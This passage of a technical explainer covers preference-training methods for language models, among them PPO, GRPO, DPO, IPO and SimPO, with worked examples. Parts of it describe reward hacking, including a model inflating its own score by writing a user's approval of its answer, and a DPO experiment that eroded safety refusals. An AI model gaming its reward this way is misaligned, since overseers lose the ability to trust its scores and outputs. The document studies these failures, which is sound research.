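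Suppose the example response has three tokens whose log-ratios are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, which add up to 2. With β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.03. The last token also receives the score of 1.5, so the three rewards add up to 1.3 as before.

To estimate the advantages, PPO usually combines the rewards and the value model's predictions through generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It first computes, for each token t,

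δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

where rₜ is the token's reward, Vₜ is the prediction before the token and Vₜ₊₁ is the prediction after it, which is zero once the response has ended. The advantage is then

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training normally leaves this out.) The table uses predictions of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9.

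| Token | Reward | Prediction before the token | Advantage with λ = 1 | Advantage with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Second | −0.12 | 1.1 | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| Third | 1.47 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With λ = 1, each advantage is the total remaining reward minus the value model's prediction. The second token gets credit because the response ended well, although the third token may deserve all of it. With λ = 0, the second token gets a negative advantage because the prediction fell from 1.1 to 0.9 after it. This assigns credit more specifically, but its accuracy depends on the value model. Between these two settings, a higher λ makes the advantages noisier but less dependent on the predictions.

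Clipping also has a different effect when PPO applies it to each token. If the ratio of 1.3 were the product of three equal token ratios, each would be about 1.09, and PPO would clip none of them. The same ε therefore allows a much larger change in the probability of a whole response, and the allowed change grows with the response's length.

### The four models

| Model | What it does | Does it change during PPO? |
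|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts the reward, for computing the advantage | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Normally no |

Training can record the log-probabilities of the recent copy π_old when it generates the responses, so π_old doesn't have to be kept as a fifth model. If all four models had 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the parameters alone would take 56 GB. Training the policy and the value model takes considerably more memory because it also stores gradients and other data for each of their parameters.

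Some setups need fewer models. The value model can be an extra output layer on the policy, and a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model in tasks such as coding.

### What an explicit reward offers and what it costs

The main advantage of a learned reward is that it can score unlabelled responses, including those the policy generates as it changes.

But these scores can be wrong, especially for responses unlike those in the preference data. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu, Fu and colleagues labelled only some of the pairs. The reward model gave high scores to some responses that the labels did not cover.

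A policy that trains on such errors can learn to produce them, a problem known as reward hacking. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, give repeated key phrases and irrelevant padding as examples. Yuan and colleagues guarded against another kind when they evaluated their models on dialogues, by cutting off the text wherever a new speaker began. Otherwise, a model could have raised its score by continuing past its own answer, asking the user whether the answer was harmless and helpful, and then writing the user's reply that it was.

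PPO also has many settings, including those for the KL penalty, the advantage estimates, the clipping range and the number of updates per batch. Poor choices can make PPO look worse than it is. In experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues, tuned PPO outperformed DPO. They attribute much of PPO's performance to large batches, rescaling the advantages within each batch, and the moving reference model.

### Measuring over-optimisation

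Reward hacking is hard to measure with human judges because researchers would need new labels at many points during training. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a policy with PPO against each smaller model and tracked the policy's gold score.

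The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This fall is called over-optimisation. The gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20. It is back at its starting level when the divergence reaches 148. For PPO, the size of the reward model hardly affected a, but larger reward models had a smaller b, so training could go further before the gold score fell.

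Random errors in the reward model would not by themselves explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that the reward model scores 2 points above average would then have an expected gold score 1 point above average. Training would still raise the gold score, but by less than the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must take some other form or that the reward model has errors of another kind.

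A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. Beyond that point, the policy lost part of its gains. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

The gold model made these measurements affordable, but they are limited because its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human ones, and it had the same architecture as the models that learned from it. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 study at Anthropic that used human preferences. The researchers split the data in half, trained one reward model on each half and trained policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed at first, but at high rewards the model used in training scored the policies too highly.

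Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and other methods that train directly on preferences. The formula for PPO also fitted the results of these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score.

More labels help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

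√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the policy may reach. While K is smaller than log M, letting the policy move further raises the gain. Beyond that point the labels are the limit, and further training risks over-optimisation. In this regime, doubling the gain would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

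The proposal treats training as choosing the best of many random draws. For large n, the best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't support a choice among more than 2M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The first two are too close to separate clearly, although the square root fitted better for the larger reward models.

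In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. They leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work, so their result suggests how much PPO can gain from better data but doesn't establish it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still lists reward hacking among the field's persistent problems.

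### GRPO: PPO without the value model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the value model with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the advantages are about 1.29, 0.37, −0.18 and −1.47. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If all the responses get the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards don't contribute to the policy update. GRPO also removes the KL penalty from the reward and subtracts it directly from the objective.

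By 2026, GRPO and its variants had replaced PPO in much of the published work on reasoning, where a program can often check the answer. Wang and colleagues describe GRPO's use in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Magistral, all released in 2025. OLMo 3 and Magistral were also trained without the KL penalty. The change is less clear for training on human preferences, because Wang and colleagues still call PPO the dominant algorithm for that at scale. However, the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used GRPO for preferences too, with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. Many developers of commercial models don't publish their training methods, so PPO's remaining share is hard to estimate.

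## DPO: a reward from the policy and the reference model together

PPO needs four models to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty. DPO starts from the same objective. The policy that maximises it has a known formula, which Rafailov and colleagues solved for the reward. This expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so preference pairs can train the policy directly.

### Deriving the loss

For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

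E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the responses y that the policy generates. The KL divergence is itself an average, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Dividing everything by −β therefore turns the task into minimising

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

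This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1 over all possible responses. They generally don't, so the next step divides them by their sum,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and calls the resulting distribution π\*. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore

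π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose A, B, C and D from the earlier example are the only possible responses, their scores are the rewards, and β is 0.5. The reference probabilities in the table are invented.

| Response | Reward r | π_ref | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π\* | β log(π\*/π_ref) |
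|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.605 | 0.315 | 0.573 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.890 | 0.463 | 0.073 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.366 | 0.191 | −0.227 |
| D | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.031 | −0.927 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | Z = 1.922 | 1.00 | |

A has the highest reward, but B stays the most likely response because it started with four times A's probability. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. With β = 0.1, A's optimal probability would be 0.97.

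For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, and even estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last column of the table shows the first of these two terms. In every row it is lower than the reward by β log Z(x), which is 0.327.

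Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π\*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π\*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

For A over D, the difference is 0.573 + 0.927 = 1.5, the same as the difference between the original rewards. If the two responses answered different prompts, their values of Z would differ and would not cancel.

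Nobody knows π\*, so DPO puts the policy π_θ in its place and adjusts θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Computing the DPO loss takes four log-probabilities, one from each model for each response. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to y_w and −42 to y_l. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero at first and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the policy's log-probabilities to −38 and −45, the log-ratios become 2 and −3. With β = 0.1, the difference inside σ is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.47.

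### The reward that remains

Raheja and Pochhi write that the cancellation of Z(x) enables "reward-free optimization". This is misleading, because DPO removes the separate reward model but still has a reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO fits this implicit reward to the preference labels with the same loss used to train PPO's reward model. Lambert makes the same point in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that DPO is "learning a reward model at its core".

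DPO's form of reward doesn't restrict which preferences it can express. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they lead to the same predicted preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_ref). The second and last columns of the table show equivalent rewards.

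As a result, the implicit reward can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. A separately trained reward model has the same limitation in principle, because pairwise labels determine rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

The implicit reward measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. In the table, A has the highest implicit reward but is less likely than B. A policy can therefore have a low DPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response, if the reference model strongly favoured that response. The SimPO paper criticises this mismatch between reward and likelihood.

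### When one response always wins

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even without this assumption, as long as best-fitting rewards exist. For example, when preferences form a cycle, both methods still lead to the policy that is optimal for the best-fitting rewards.

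When one response always wins against another, no finite rewards fit the labels best. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a win probability of exactly 1 only for an infinite reward gap, so a larger gap always fits the labels better.

The effect on the policy is easiest to see with two possible responses that the reference model considers equally likely. If a share p of the labels favours y_w, the DPO loss is lowest when

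β log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) = log(p / (1 − p))

The table gives the resulting probability of y_w. It also includes Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose.

| Labels favouring y_w | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

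When 80% or 99% of the labels favour y_w, raising β keeps the DPO policy's probability of y_w closer to the reference model's 0.50. When all the labels favour y_w, the optimal probability is 1 whatever the value of β, even 1,000. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap, which no finite penalty can offset.

A small sample of labels is often unanimous even though people's preferences rarely are. If people prefer y_w 80% of the time, three independent judges will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label will always look unanimous.

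IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

(log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β))²

The IPO loss is zero when the difference between the log-ratios is 1/(2β), and it rises again if the difference grows larger. With β = 5, the target is 0.1 for every pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one by more than the target, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

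Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on three invented responses, with one label for each pair and a consistent ranking. DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when the penalty was strong. They did not test language models. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so labels on other pairs can limit this shift, and developers can also stop training early.

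A separate reward model has the same problem in theory, because its loss also keeps falling as the gap grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. RLHF is therefore more robust here because developers usually regularise its reward model, not because of that model's Bradley-Terry loss.

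The KL penalty also works differently during training. PPO applies it to the responses the current policy generates. DPO does not, and Raheja and Pochhi note that its KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution.

### Limits of the policy and the data

The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent π\*. It treats each response's probability as something training can set independently, but a real network computes all of them from one set of parameters, so changing its answer to one prompt can change its answers to many others.

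If the network can't represent π\*, DPO and PPO can produce different approximations of it, even with the same labels and β. DPO fits the pairs in its dataset, so common pairs have the most influence. PPO maximises the penalised reward on responses generated by the policy, so responses it almost never generates have little effect. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The term appears in the title of a 2026 conference paper, *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it*, which is cited in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025).

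The data also have to cover the responses that matter. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, where the dataset compares only y₁ and y₂. Suppose the loss is lowest when y₁ is twice as likely as y₂. Probabilities of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.34 for the three responses satisfy this, but so do 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, or 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. In the last case the policy almost always writes y₃, which nobody has judged.

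The KL-penalised objective has one optimum, but finding it requires the reward of y₃. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) describes the same restriction in practice, where DPO learns only from the two stored responses and does not use what the reference model would write itself. Rafailov and colleagues normally reduce the problem by sampling the pairs from the reference model. When the pairs come from an unavailable model, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, which makes it more likely to produce responses like the stored ones. Collecting new responses during training also reduces the problem.

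### What one update does

The gradient shows how the loss changes the policy. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute, and the gradient for one pair is

−β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, with equal weight on each. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) has the same form as the weight in the reward model's training, but uses the implicit reward gap.

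| Implicit reward gap, r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) | Weight |
|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 |
| 2 (right order) | 0.12 |
| 4 (right order) | 0.02 |

DPO gives the largest weights to pairs that the implicit reward ranks opposite to their labels. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weighting, the model could degenerate. But the weight can be large either because the policy has yet to learn a pair or because an annotator labelled it the wrong way round. A mislabelled pair keeps a large weight until the implicit reward ranks it the way the wrong label does.

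The weight also falls slowly when β is small, so the loss keeps separating the two responses long after their order is right. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the log-ratios. The policy's odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must then be e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the reference model's. If each response has 200 tokens, a shift of only 0.05 in log-probability per token is enough, upward in the preferred response and downward in the rejected one.

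### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the preferred response often becomes less likely even though the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the earlier example, the log-probabilities started at −40 for the preferred response and −42 for the rejected one. The table compares two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

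| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference between log-ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred response rises | −35 | −50 | 13 | 0.24 |
| Both responses fall | −45 | −60 | 13 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the preferred response is about 150 times less likely than at the start, but the loss is the same as in the row above. IPO allows this too, because it limits how far the ratio between the two responses can move but not how far each response moves from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this objection to IPO.

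The loss permits displacement, which happens because each update's push to raise the preferred response's probability interferes with its push to lower the rejected response's. A language model represents its current context as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and each token has a list of its own. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. When DPO trains the model to prefer one token to another, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. This also raises the score of any other token whose list points the same way.

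An invented model has three possible answers, with token lists No = (1, 2), Never = (2, 1) and Yes = (−1, 1), and is trained to prefer No to Never. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1). A step of this size raises No's score by 1 and lowers Never's by 1, but it raises Yes's by 2. If the hidden embedding starts at (1, 2) and the token lists stay fixed, the probabilities change as follows.

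| Steps | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

At first, probability moves from "Never" to "No". Once "Never" has little probability left, probability moves from "No" to "Yes". The loss falls at every step, but after five steps the model usually answers "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

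Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained most |
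|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case form, which count as separate tokens. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

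According to *LeanPO* (2025), earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, and the preceding SFT stage. These factors may make displacement worse, but the experiments show that it can occur without them. One prompt with one-token answers was enough to cause it, and it also occurred without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO.

### Which pairs cause it, and what it can do

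For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's hidden embeddings over all the tokens of each response, giving H_w for the preferred response and H_l for the rejected one:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

The first term multiplies the two sums entry by entry and adds up the results, and the second does the same for H_w with itself. A high score means the model represents the responses similarly, so pushing one down tends to push the other down.

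They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, though in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. Similarity in wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

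This complicates the choice of a rejected response. One that is close to the preferred response is more informative, but training on the pair is also more likely to lower the probability of both if the model represents them similarly.

In their most serious example, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. Both models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training shifted probability from refusals to answers that complied with the requests. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The declines on held-out prompts were similar.

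Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline, as did training on a separate dataset with human labels and responses from many models. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Lambert considers its practical effect uncertain but mentions displacement as a possible reason online methods can outperform DPO.

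Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly supported the similarity explanation. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that an update can lower the preferred response's probability when the two responses are similar. In its experiment, the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, much as No's did in the invented example. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single update on one pair also raised the likelihood of lightly edited versions of the preferred response. An update therefore affects responses outside the pair, which may contribute to displacement.

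Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) argues that pairs of similar responses can contain useful information even if they are unsuitable for a loss based on the gap. If so, filtering them out wastes data. Its method looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, not just widen the gap.

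### Adding a supervised term

A simpler remedy is to give DPO a supervised term like CPO's:

L_total = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w | x)

where λ sets the strength of the new term. In the earlier example, DPO gave the same loss whether the preferred response rose to −35 or fell to −45. The supervised term adds 35λ in the first case and 45λ in the second, so training now favours the first. The term also opposes displacement when the preferred response loses probability to something outside the pair. In the invented example, it would push back against Yes as well as Never.

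In the refusal experiment, adding this term to DPO prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering by CHES score raised the rates more. The term trains the policy to imitate preferred responses even when they are poor. It also changes the objective, so the optimum is no longer the π\* from the derivation.

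## RRHF, CPO and SimPO: rewards from the policy's own probabilities

RRHF, CPO and SimPO don't use a reference model, unlike DPO. They compute a response's reward from the policy's own log-probability alone, so the reward rises whenever the policy becomes more likely to write that response. Their losses combine the same few parts in different ways.

| Method | Reward for a response | Shape of the preference loss | Target margin | Supervised term |
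|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-probability | Hinge | No | Yes |
| CPO | β × summed log-probability | Logistic | No | Yes |
| SimPO | β × average log-probability | Logistic | Yes | No |

### RRHF: a hinge loss on average log-probabilities

For each of the k responses to a prompt, RRHF computes the policy's average log-probability per token,

p_i = log π_θ(y_i | x) / |y_i|

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. It then goes through every pair in which response i has a lower score r than response j, and adds up

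L_rank = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j)

A pair contributes nothing if the better response already has the higher average. Otherwise it contributes the difference between the two averages. The full loss adds a supervised term for y_best, the response with the highest score:

L = L_rank − log π_θ(y_best | x)

Suppose the policy gives the responses A, B, C and D from the earlier example average log-probabilities of −1.3, −1.1, −1.2 and −1.6. A has the best score, but its average is 0.2 below B's and 0.1 below C's. The other four pairs are in the right order, so L_rank is 0.3. The ranking loss pushes A's average up with a weight of 2, because two pairs act on it, and pushes B's and C's down with a weight of 1 each. It doesn't push D's average because every pair that includes D is already in the right order.

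The function max(0, p_i − p_j) is a hinge loss. It falls linearly until the order is right and then stays at zero, whereas the logistic loss in DPO, CPO and SimPO keeps falling. The table compares the two losses for a preferred and a rejected response, with no scaling factor or target margin. The gradient columns show how strongly each loss pushes the two averages apart.

| p_w − p_l | Hinge loss | Hinge gradient | Logistic loss | Logistic gradient |
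|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

RRHF's ranking loss is a hinge loss that falls to zero once two responses are in the right order, so it doesn't favour an ever larger gap between them, as DPO's loss does when labels are unanimous. However, the preferred response may be only barely ahead, so a small change in the policy can reverse the order. The earlier summarisation method that inspired RRHF's ranking loss required a lead that grew with the distance between two responses in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues dropped this requirement because they got good results without it and tuning it took time.

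The RRHF paper also tests whether training made the policy's average log-probability a usable reward, by measuring how often it was higher for the response that people preferred. Guessing would score 50%. Alpaca scored 45.1% before training, 61.8% after RRHF and 46.0% after PPO. The reward model that supplied the training scores reached 68.5%. PPO can therefore improve what a policy writes without making its log-probabilities a good guide to the quality of other responses.

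### CPO: summed log-probabilities and a supervised term

CPO's loss for one preference pair is

L = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x)) − log π_θ(y_w | x)

The first term of CPO's loss, the preference term, is the DPO loss without the reference model's probabilities. Those would cancel if the reference model gave every response the same probability, and Xu and colleagues support dropping them with a theorem.

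Xu and colleagues derive CPO's supervised term from a constraint on the KL divergence between an ideal policy and the policy being trained. They assume that the ideal policy always writes the preferred translation, so it gives y_w a probability of 1. The divergence is then log 1 − log π_θ(y_w | x), which equals −log π_θ(y_w | x), the ordinary SFT loss. Turning the constraint into a term of the loss introduces a multiplier λ, which they set to 1.

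The assumption is unrealistic because most sentences have several good translations. But whether the term helps or hurts doesn't depend on its derivation, and RRHF includes the same term without deriving it.

CPO's preference term pushes a rejected response down even if it is nearly as good as the preferred one. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) reports that CPO tends to penalise such responses too much, and therefore uses ARPO, a CPO variant designed to reduce this effect. This matters especially for CPO's own training data, where the rejected translation often came from a strong system and could be very good.

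### SimPO: average log-probabilities and a target margin

SimPO uses the same average as RRHF, but puts it into a logistic loss and subtracts a target margin γ:

L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)

SimPO's β is much larger than DPO's. Meng and colleagues used 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO and searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, which is often close to −1 whatever the length of the response, while a sum over tokens can reach −100 or lower. The average therefore needs a larger factor to have a similar effect on the loss.

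The preferred response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by exactly γ when its average log-probability per token is higher by γ/β. The geometric mean of its token probabilities is then exp(γ/β) times that of the rejected response. The table gives the values Meng and colleagues chose for each model.

| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Ratio of mean token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
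| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The target for Mistral-Base is therefore far more demanding than the one for Mistral-Instruct. The loss does not guarantee a lead of at least γ, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that γ ensures one. A pair that never reaches the target just has a higher loss. A pair that reaches it exactly still has a loss of 0.69, so training continues to separate the two responses.

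γ gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, but only by a small margin. It also makes the first updates stronger. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair, while SimPO starts with about σ(γ), or 0.83 for γ = 1.6, if the two responses have similar average log-probabilities. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) describes this difference using a ratio that starts at 1 for DPO and close to e^γ for SimPO.

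### One pair under four losses

The following invented pair shows how differently the four offline losses can treat the same responses.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 20 | 10 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −22 | −12 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −24 | −11 |
| Average log-probability under the policy | −1.1 | −1.2 |

The next table leaves out the supervised terms of CPO and RRHF. For the three logistic losses, the margin is the number inside σ. The last two columns show how strongly an update pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down.

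| Loss | Calculation | Margin | Loss value | Push on preferred | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.1 × (2 + 1) | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| CPO, preference term (β = 0.1) | 0.1 × (−22 + 12) | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | 2 × (−1.1 + 1.2) − 1 | −0.8 | 1.171 | 0.069 | 0.138 |
| RRHF, ranking loss | max(0, −1.2 + 1.1) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DPO ranks the pair correctly because the policy is more likely than the reference model to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected one. CPO ranks it wrongly because the preferred response has more tokens and therefore a lower total log-probability. SimPO ranks it correctly, but the preferred response's reward is only 0.2 higher, short of the target margin of 1. RRHF's ranking loss is already zero.

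The push on each token is β × σ(−0.3) for DPO and β × σ(1.0) for CPO. For SimPO, it is β × σ(0.8) divided by the number of tokens in the response, so each token in the shorter response gets twice the push. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a response's total push is the push per token times its length. DPO's total is 20 × 0.043 = 0.85 for the preferred response and 10 × 0.043 = 0.43 for the rejected one, while SimPO's is 1.38 for both. Meng and colleagues also conclude from their analysis of the gradients that long responses can dominate DPO training in this way.

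The supervised term can be much stronger than any of these pushes. In the CPO and RRHF papers, it sums over the tokens and acts on the preferred response's log-probability with a weight of 1, almost 14 times the 0.073 from CPO's preference term. For this pair, CPO would be close to plain SFT with a slight push away from the rejected response, and RRHF would be identical to SFT.

Averaging the supervised term over tokens reduces its weight to 1/20, or 0.05, and CPO's pushes become 0.123 on the preferred response and 0.073 on the rejected one. Programmers normally use the cross-entropy functions in common deep-learning libraries for SFT, and these average over tokens by default. A program can therefore give the supervised term far less influence than the published formula does, even with the same λ. This is worth checking when comparing implementations of CPO or RRHF.

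Giving the preference loss more weight does not necessarily help. In preliminary experiments, Yuan and colleagues multiplied RRHF's ranking loss by 10 and by 100 and got worse results than with equal weights.

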